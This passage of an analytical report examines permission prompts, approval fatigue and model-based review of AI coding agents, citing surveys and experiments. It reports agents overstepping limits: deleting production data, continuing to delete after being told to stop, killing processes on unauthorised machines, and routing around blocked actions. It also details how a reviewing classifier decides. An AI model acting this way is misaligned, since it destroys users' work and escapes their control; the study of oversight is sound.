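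Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. On the other 82, success fell from 72.5% without restrictions to 65.1% with them. The additional failures were mostly runs that hit the time limit or ended in a wrong answer. The share of runs in which the agent gave up early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Runs that hit the network restriction did so 10.5 times on average. In 200 restricted runs that the researchers read closely, all by one agent on two tasks, nearly all the extra cost came from building workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source because the agent could not download it.

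The agents were not disobeying when they persisted, since nobody had told them to stop, and users often want an agent to find another route. But a third of the runs with complete records under the strictest restrictions included at least one action that the policy blocked. With full permissions, all of those actions would have gone ahead, and nobody would have known that an ordinary company policy forbade them. Most were probably harmless attempts to download something. Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of restrictions, not the damage they prevent. Their single round of tests also cannot show whether agents are getting better.

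OpenAI's results suggest that Astra is better than Sol at respecting limits, at least when the limit comes with an explanation. When a workplace system displayed a warning or denied access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, but 19% is still a high rate for an agent whose user has stopped watching it.

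### Whether watching can replace approving

Anthropic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from its study. It argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that these numbers are not directly comparable, since one is the time a person would need and the other is the time the agent ran. It also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

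This is good evidence that users could hand over longer jobs and get useful work back, but not that they could safely hand over the power to delete. A 50% success rate doesn't measure what an agent breaks in the half of its attempts that fail. A longer job also contains more actions, so an agent with a constant error rate per action does more damage per job.

Anthropic also argues that experienced users still supervise their agents, but differently. Instead of approving each step, they let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong, which would explain why auto-approval and interruptions rise together. This is a reasonable way to supervise a capable colleague. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that even experienced users leave more than 90% of work steps alone. That figure doesn't tell us much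 either, because most steps need no intervention. We would need to know how often users interrupt when they should, which can't be determined from an interruption rate alone.

The reasons people gave for interrupting, as Claude classified them, were mostly not about danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Others had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the requirements. "Excessive" may include some overreach, and the published list is incomplete. Anthropic concedes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

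Reading an agent's output in real time is close to impossible. In the follow-up study, Anthropic found that the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take about ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median turn lasts 45 seconds. A supervisor has to skim, and someone skimming can more easily notice that an agent is going in the wrong direction than spot one wrong folder name in a command.

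Interruption works when trouble builds up over several visible steps. Grigorev stopped his agent while it was creating unwanted infrastructure, and nothing was lost at that stage. At PocketOS, a person watching closely might have stepped in when the agent began searching unrelated files for a token. But once the agent sent the deletion request, the volume was gone in nine seconds. Deleting the 48,218 files took 103 seconds, probably too little time for someone to notice the problem, understand it and interrupt. Yue noticed and sent her agent several messages telling it to stop, but it kept deleting.

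In other cases the user can only object afterwards. In OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 on internal traffic, one user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it picked three others without asking and killed the processes running on them. It stopped when the user objected, but unsaved work on one machine may already have been lost. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, mentions a model that had to end a single evaluation and instead ended every user's evaluations, which even an attentive supervisor would have learned only when everyone else did.

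The agent can also stop itself. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. Because the agent asks before it acts, its questions can prevent a fast deletion that a user might be too slow to interrupt. But this safeguard depends on the model recognising the danger, and Operator bought a dozen eggs because of the same weakness.

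Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in users delegating more. In August it promoted auto mode partly because it lets Claude work longer without interruption, with adopters on business plans completing about 25% more code submissions. Its advice to policymakers not to require human approval for every action would also spare its product a good deal of friction. OpenAI has a similar interest, and told customers at Astra's launch that they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence". These interests don't make the counts wrong, and Anthropic is candid about the counts' limits. But outsiders cannot rerun an analysis of private sessions, and terms like "overhang" imply that unused autonomy is waste, when some of it may be sensible caution.

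Anthropic is right to advise regulators against requiring approval for every action, which would produce many prompts about harmless commands. It suggests they ask instead whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters. If an action finishes in seconds and cannot be undone, people can intervene only before it starts, so Anthropic's own standard calls for a pause at that point. These pauses would be few if irreversible actions are as rare as the API data suggest. But such actions can be hard to recognise in advance, as when Grigorev saw `terraform destroy` as a way to remove duplicates.

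## Why users switch permission prompts off

A permission prompt before an irreversible action protects nobody if the user has turned prompts off or approves them unread. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August its figure was 97%. Giri and Raina (2026) reported in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that, during one week, people using Amazon's Kiro from the command line approved 97.1% of its requests and started 13.4% of sessions with approvals switched off.

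### What an approval rate can show

An approval rate depends both on how carefully users read the prompts and on how often the agent proposes something they should refuse. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a harmful action, a user who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.9% of them, 0.1 percentage points less than a user who approves everything without reading.

If harmful prompts are that rare, users who refuse 7% of prompts must mostly be refusing for other reasons, such as the agent's clumsy approach to the task, so at least some users read the prompts. But the average approval rate may hide large differences between users. It would be 93% whether every user refused 7% of prompts or half approved everything and the other half refused 14%.

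Attentive users could easily approve 93% of permission prompts, as Claude Code's users did, if most of the requested actions were harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. That model cannot get bored, yet it approved 99.1% of the requests in OpenAI's internal traffic. The comparison is loose, because the work and the rules differ between the two cases, and the reviewing model lets some dangerous actions through.

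The approval rate may have risen from 93% to 97% because the agent proposed fewer bad commands, not because users became more tired. Anthropic did not explain the change. A better measure of fatigue would be how often users approve prompts for harmful commands, and how that rate changes with repetition, the stakes, the user's experience and the prompt's wording.

### Four explanations

People might approve nearly everything for at least four reasons, which predict different things.

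| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Attention declines with repetition | People catch fewer harmful actions as prompts accumulate, and more after a break |
| Skipping is a reasonable way to save time | People read when the stakes look high and skip when they look low, from the first prompt onwards |
| The agent has earned trust | People read less after good experience with an agent, and more after it fails or its model changes |
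| People cannot understand the prompt | People catch obvious dangers and miss obscure ones, even when they are rested and trying |

All four reasons can apply to the same person at once, but they call for different remedies. Showing fewer prompts would help someone who is tired of them, but not someone who cannot tell what a command does.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of users' own reasons in *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, 20.6% that they approve by default, and 33.6% that they had become less careful over time. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these groups overlap.

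These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the survey also understates the share who have become less careful. The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, and the study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for how common each reason is.

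### Repetition

The idea that users tire of prompts is older than AI agents. Research on security warnings found that people can pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Salerno and colleagues recount studies of Android phones in which users paid limited attention to app permissions and often did not understand them. In the 2000s, most people also ignored browser warnings about a website's security certificate. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers reduced this problem by simplifying the wording, showing fewer warnings and making the safe choice automatic. Because they changed all three, it is unclear from this history how much of the problem was due to repetition.

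Anthropic has since measured the effect of repeated prompts directly, with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. In each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That drop is consistent with fatigue, but fatigue within the session cannot explain why most testers approved the dangerous command even early on. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own jobs. The testers also had little to lose, since the project was not theirs. The drop may partly reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, if those who clicked fastest were the most likely to get that far.

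An ordinary session may not contain 50 prompts. Kiro asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls, so a session of about 40 actions, roughly typical for Claude Code, would produce about six prompts. Zhong and colleagues write of hundreds of prompts per session, and long tasks may well reach that. For users with shorter sessions, fatigue would have to build up over days or weeks. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described something like this. Permissions had been a real concern at first, but after enough similar requests, "I stopped caring".

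### Time and deadlines

Other practitioners sounded more busy than tired. One said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Someone under that much time pressure may be as likely to skip the first prompt of the day as the fiftieth.

If people skip prompts to save time, we would expect them to check the riskiest requests most carefully, and they report doing so. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

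Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar pattern among 203 developers, with some exceptions. When asked about seven types of agent action, 64% of the developers said they often approved at least one type without close review. They evidently made some distinctions between types, since the share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet and outside services, at 36%.

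The exceptions are hard to explain as a sensible way to save effort. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap barely shrank when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it seems to be more than a result of heavy users hearing about more incidents and facing more prompts. Knowing that agents can be dangerous did not seem to make people review their actions more closely, though people who follow the subject may also be more willing to admit their own lapses.

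Some developers may skip prompts because they plan to check the finished code instead. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Code review is a poor substitute for checking prompts, because a command that deletes a database may leave no trace in the code.

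### Trust

Users may also switch prompts off because they trust the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% said they watch an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. But one interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

Wu and colleagues compared developers' approval habits with how much independence they gave agents in different kinds of work, such as planning and testing. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more independence also more often approved actions without close review. None of 110 comparisons linked greater independence to the use of any particular safeguard, so these developers did not make up for the lighter review with other precautions. Either trust or impatience could explain this pattern.

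Users auto-approve more as they gain experience, but this could also reflect either trust or fatigue, because experienced users have seen both more successes and more prompts. Following the same users through a change of model would help to separate the two explanations. Users who trusted the old model because of its record would probably read prompts more carefully until the new one had its own record, while those who were tired of prompts would keep approving them as before.

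### Prompts that people cannot read

Some prompts leave out information that even a careful user with plenty of time would need to judge the action. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of uninformative prompts and 80 of auto-approve, but the 31 is probably an undercount, because someone has to work out afterwards that the prompt did not show what mattered. The two causes also reinforce each other, since a user who has read several prompts closely and learned nothing from them has good reason to stop reading them.

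The way practitioners read permission requests makes obscure commands more dangerous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. These checks work for a command that deletes one named file, but they fail for `python3 setup.py`, where any harmful code is inside the script. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

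People seem to miss fewer threats when a command is easy to recognise as dangerous. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. The average player missed about a third of the threats, but players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Misplaced trust is unlikely to explain the difference, because the players knew there were threats to find. However, about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, far more than any real user should meet. People who expect a threat every few prompts look harder, so the players' miss rates are a poor guide to an ordinary working day.

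Claude Code's users reject many more plans than permission prompts, and this may also be because plans are easier to understand. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive or privileged commands without close review. Careful people may just be more likely to check both diffs and commands. But tiredness or haste alone would hardly explain why the same users scrutinize plans so much more than prompts.

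### "Don't ask again"

In many harnesses, the prompt that interrupts the user's work also includes an option to stop similar prompts in future. The user sees this option when they are most annoyed, and by choosing it they decide all later cases while thinking about only one. It saves time immediately, whereas the broad rule it creates may never cause harm. At ten seconds each, 50 prompts a day take more than eight minutes of a developer's time.

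Such rules can be very broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run every command beginning with `python` outside the sandbox. They also found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off, even though prompts remained on for the first copy.

Permissions are also easier to widen than to narrow. Wang and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that "always allow" silently expands what an agent may do, and that only two of the 21 systems they surveyed had any way to shrink permissions again. A user can widen permissions with one keystroke while the prompt is open, but to narrow them must remember the rule later, when nothing has gone wrong. Some users also turn sandboxes off altogether when they block legitimate work.

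Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. A product that learns from a user's clicks might register a preference for running all such actions, when the user only wanted to finish before a deadline. The same caution applies to "don't ask again", although that is at least an explicit choice.

### What ten seconds of reading is worth

Skipping a permission prompt can be reasonable if reading it costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. For a developer whose time costs $90 an hour, ten seconds of reading costs $0.25. The expected loss prevented is the probability that the action is harmful, times the share of harmful actions a reader catches, times the loss a harmful action would cause.

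One experiment gives plausible figures for how long people spend on each prompt and how often they catch overreach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They took an average of 142.1 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per prompt, and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The participants did not work in software, and seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so developers facing mostly harmless commands might do better or worse.

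With a catch rate of 60% and a possible loss of $10,000, reading a prompt is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above $0.25 ÷ (0.6 × $10,000), or about 1 in 24,000. If the possible loss is $50, the threshold rises to 1 in 120. The table adds two lower catch rates from Anthropic's test, 13.6% for testers overall and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

| Share of harmful actions caught | Reading pays above this probability if the loss is $10,000 | If the loss is $50 |
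|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 13.6% | 1 in 5,440 | 1 in 27 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 |

The lower rows probably underestimate how often reading a prompt catches a harmful action, because Anthropic's testers included people who clicked without looking. The stakes matter even more than the catch rate. If one action in 2,000 is harmful, a developer who catches 60% of harmful actions by reading prompts should read those about a $10,000 database and skip those about a $50 test folder. An employer who demanded careful reading for the test folder would be wasting money.

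A permission prompt stops the agent and breaks the user's concentration, whether or not the user reads it. Someone who approves every prompt unread is still interrupted but gets no protection, so switching the prompts off saves them time without making them less safe.

The user who reads the prompts may also not be the one who bears the loss, so skipping them can make sense for that user even when it leaves people worse off overall. A freelancer who deletes a client's $10,000 database might lose only a $50 fee, and would then read prompts only as carefully as a $50 loss warrants. At PocketOS, much of the damage fell on car-rental firms that had never seen a prompt.

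The larger problem is that cheap and expensive mistakes often produce the same prompt. For example, the prompt for a migration command may look the same whether the command will reach a test database or the live one. Suppose a developer sees 100 such prompts, 99 about test data worth $50 and one about production data worth $10,000, and each action has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful. Reading all 100 costs $25. If the developer catches 60% of the harmful actions, reading the prompts prevents an expected loss of about $4.50, of which $3 comes from the production prompt. A developer who cannot tell the prompts apart therefore saves money by skipping them all, even though reading the production prompt alone would cost only 25 cents and prevent that $3 expected loss.

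If the harness marked the production prompt, the developer could spend $0.25 on reading it, prevent $3 of expected loss and ignore the other 99. Developers seem to want something like this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and add a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it can't.

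A label like that requires the harness to look up what a command will touch, because the command's text may not show this, and probably didn't in the Opus 5 case.

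## Whether a person who is asked stops the harmful action

A permission prompt, even one marked "production", stops a harmful action only if the harness shows it, the user understands what the action will do, and the user is willing to refuse. Operator bought the eggs without asking. A user asked to approve `python3 setup.py` cannot tell from the command what the script will do. A developer with three hours to deliver a piece of work may understand a risky command and approve it anyway.

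Users stop a harmful action only if the harness asks them about it, they understand the prompt, and they refuse, so modest failure rates compound. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, users stop only about half of the harmful actions.

### Understanding what the prompt is about

Most studies record only whether people approved a request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) also tested whether people understood the request. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

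In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv` and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so someone could read the whole request and find no reason to refuse.

Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt.

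| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

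Unsafe approvals fell by more than half as comprehension rose, and most of the drop came from giving people more facts. Whether reorganising the facts also helped is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 percentage points to an increase of 3.8. Only 20 people used each version, and the analysis was not preregistered. Everyone made the same number of decisions, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the pattern. Some approvals that look careless probably happen because people lack information.

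Even with the fullest display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also took twice as long with it as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts a day would take nearly half an hour.

People are also poor judges of whether they have checked something properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden fault. The faulty code passed the supplied checks, which participants knew covered only basic functionality. They left the fault in place in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a fault as when they had fixed one. The time they took was a better indicator, averaging 5.8 minutes when they missed a fault and 10.8 minutes when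 they fixed one.

These participants were reviewing finished code, not answering permission prompts, but one result may carry over. In some tasks the supplied checks failed visibly, which alerted people that the agent could be wrong. They then fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a trouble-free task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people do not stay alert for long after a visible failure.

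### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

In Yan's experiment, 113 participants in the United States each supervised an assistant through a simulated day in which it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. The tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass and reading private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language, including any amount or recipient, so obscure commands cannot explain the results.

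One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model had approved eight harmless actions in advance, so they decided only the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They then decided the actions that fell under "ask".

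The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt reached them.

| Overreach action | Asked about every action | After model pre-screening | Under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
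| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All except the airport call | 32.4% | 39.8% | 60.7% |

The airport call inflates the totals. It was the only overreach that most of the first group approved, and approving a free call to confirm a flight is poor evidence that people let agents do harm. Without the call, people who were asked about everything approved about a third of the overreach, and the order of the three groups stays the same.

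Pre-screening removed eight harmless prompts, but people were no stricter with the rest. Their slightly higher approval rate could be due to chance. The instructions also gave them a reason to be suspicious, by saying that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. Fewer prompts might help more in a long working day than in an 11-minute session.

The 35 people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they mostly put off the decision until the assistant asked for permission. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 when asked. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no useful work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their messages.

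The 66.8% overstates how much worse this group did. People who had chosen "never" saw no prompt for those actions, so their refusals are missing from the figure. The gap is smaller but still large when automatic blocks and approvals are included, with 60.4% of all overreach going ahead under user-written rules, compared with 40.3% in the group that was asked about everything. Without the airport call, the figures are about 55% and 32%. Yan also assigned the last few recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the randomisation, but the participants recruited before then show a similar gap.

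It is unclear why writing rules would make people more lenient. They may have felt they had already taken precautions, but the three designs differed in too many ways to test this. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, including those who blocked the least.

### Consent and going along

Some of these approvals may be real consent. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. A traveller offered $12 insurance may want it, in which case approving it gives the missing permission and the prompt has worked as intended.

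Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should do various things automatically, ask first or never do them. In the group with its own rules, 56 of the overreach prompts were about actions the same person had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of the 56, and 17 of the 35 people did this at least once. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, but consent is a less convincing explanation when someone allows an action minutes after ruling it out.

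The accounts were also fictional, with no one's real bank transactions or private messages on the screen. People may be more permissive with such accounts than with their own.

People may also go along with an agent's suggestion because they have no strong view of their own. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal analysis, who each analysed data with a coding agent. For four choices of method, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

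The specialists were taking advice rather than approving commands, and agreeing was not a mistake because both options were defensible. But the experiment shows that expertise does not stop people from adopting an agent's proposal as their own. Grigorev did something similar when he accepted `terraform destroy`, although that proposal was disastrous.

Refusing can also take more effort than approving, because the agent may then propose another version of the same idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users reject a whole approach so that they don't have to refuse each variation.

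### What 203 developers reported

Developers should be better than Yan's participants at judging commands, but even among careful code reviewers, 61% told Wu and colleagues that they often approved some type of action without close review. This was more common among developers who knew of incidents (70%) than among those who did not (43%).

Of these developers, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions, which was the most common safeguard, while only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. A developer who approves a bad command and keeps no log may have trouble working out later what happened.

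How much freedom an agent got depended more on the developer than on the type of work. On a five-point scale, the developers rated how independently they let agents work in each of 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. In security and compliance work, 39% of developers gave agents a lot of independence, compared with 51% in documentation, a smaller gap than one might expect given the difference in stakes.

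The other 70% of the variation fits neither pattern. Some of it is measurement error, and some may come from developers who each adjust an agent's freedom to the activity in their own way, so the figures do not show that individual developers ignore the stakes. They suggest that permission prompts protect an employer much better with some developers than with others. Wu and colleagues sensibly recommend that teams agree on permissions together.

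Wu and colleagues collected all the answers at one point in time, so the 70% and 43% figures can't show whether hearing about disasters makes developers careless or whether warning them is useless. The approval habits may have come first, since a developer who approves actions freely is more likely to end up with an incident to report. Something else, such as a heavy workload, could also lead to both more incidents and hastier approvals. Even after adjustments, the odds of frequent unreviewed approval were about 2.8 times as high among developers aware of incidents, but the researchers did not adjust for workload.

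Self-reports add a different problem, because each developer decides what counts as "close review". Two developers might give a prompt the same quick glance, but one who has read about deleted databases might not call that close review, while a less worried colleague would.

The sample was also not random. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing duplicates, bots, failed attention checks and 251 responses completed suspiciously fast. Strict screening made sense because people were offered payment, but those who remained may not be typical. The group that knew of no incidents was small, at 46 people.

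A random sample would have made the percentages more representative but would not have shown causation. To test that, researchers would have to show incident reports to a randomly chosen group of developers, then compare what they approve with what other developers approve. They would also need to know which actions were harmful, since approving a familiar and safe command without close review is not a mistake.

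### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers included only one harmful command per person. Anthropic hired the testers through an unnamed research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. The vendor recorded how each tester answered the dangerous prompt, and nothing dangerous ran whatever the tester chose.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Model review in Claude Code blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

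| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, or about 5%. Adding their refusals to the model's would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that got past the model may have been harder for people to recognise too.

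Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make model review the default. The set-up also put the human participants at a disadvantage, since they might reasonably not have cared whether a command wiped a test machine. It is unclear how much they knew about such commands, because the announcement calls them "professional testers" while the chart caption that Willison quoted calls them "paid developers".

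Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier than real work. People tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. The command was also obviously dangerous, while some of the worst real losses came from commands that looked right. The 13.6% is therefore probably too low for a developer who sees an obvious `rm` command aimed at a database they care about, but it may be too high for dangers that the prompt does not reveal.

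Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the model blocked in this test. That figure matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Willison was persuaded that model review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

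Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged sessions with model review was 2.4%.

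These sessions involved real work, but the percentages describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of model-reviewed ones, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and manual approval would look slightly safer. Users also chose their own modes, possibly for different kinds of work. Many users in manual approval have rules that let some commands run without a prompt, so some of the harmful actions may have run without the user being asked.

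Despite the 13.6% figure, Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with the figure if people read a single important request differently from the fortieth routine one. The experiment tested only how people respond to a dangerous request in the middle of routine work.

### What a permission prompt can be relied on to do

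The experiments, including the browser game that Wauters analysed, produced very different catch rates. They also differed in how often people faced a request they should have refused.

| Experiment | Who decided | Share of requests that were harmful or overreach | Share of those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Wauters | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 67% |
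| Yan | People outside software, asked about every action | 39% | About 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Volunteers | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | Volunteers | 50% | 75.8% |

People stopped 60% or more of bad requests only in experiments where at least a third of the requests were bad. Those experiments also differed from the others in participants, tasks and stakes, so the proportion of bad requests may not fully explain the higher rates. But harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so a developer who has been approving test runs all afternoon would probably stop a smaller share of them.

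A permission prompt that the harness enforces reliably holds an action until somebody answers, so an agent cannot go ahead while its user is at lunch. The prompt also gives an attentive user the chance to stop an obvious mistake. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described an agent that asked to delete the C drive. When an agent wants to delete something, this practitioner asks it why and, if the reason is good, does the deletion by hand. Tassos had no chance to intervene when he lost the contents of his D drive in Turbo mode.

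People asked for approval cannot be relied on to stop a harmful action that looks routine or is the only dangerous one in a long session. Someone who stops 60% of dangerous requests has a 78% chance of approving at least one of the next three, if each decision is independent. Because a single mistaken approval of an irreversible action can cause permanent loss, the user's approval should not be the only safeguard for such actions.

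An approval also does not show that the user agreed to what the action did. A person who approves sending `report.csv` to an auditor has agreed to send the file, but not necessarily to disclose the raw invoices in it. A record of the click proves that the harness displayed a prompt and that someone responded. A vendor or employer who wants to hold the user responsible for the result should also have to show that the prompt included enough information for the user to recognize the danger.

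## When a second model approves instead of the user

A model that reviews an agent's actions does not get tired, as a user can. When Anthropic tested auto mode, in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions, the share of dangerous commands blocked stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the reviewing model still makes mistakes, and Claude Code now uses it by default.

### How auto mode decides

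Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed order and stops at the first step that decides the outcome. It starts with the user's or employer's deny, ask and allow rules. According to Anthropic, auto mode keeps narrow allow rules, such as one for running the project's tests, but suspends those that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one allowing every command that begins with `python`. The suspended rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

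Next, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder without review, apart from a few protected files. Anthropic allows this because review would slow down routine coding and users can inspect the edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands that change something and requests to outside services, go to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

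The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no check without any reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs. If it flags the action, the classifier reviews the same material again, reasoning before it answers, and the second answer is final. Most actions pass the quick check, so the slower one seldom runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of the agent's commands, which could contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only the tool calls let the fewest dangerous actions through but also blocked things that users had plainly asked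 for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue, and the user usually doesn't have to do anything. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

### Whether the user authorised this effect

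Users often want dangerous things done, so the classifier must check whether the user authorised an action's particular effect as well as whether the action is dangerous.

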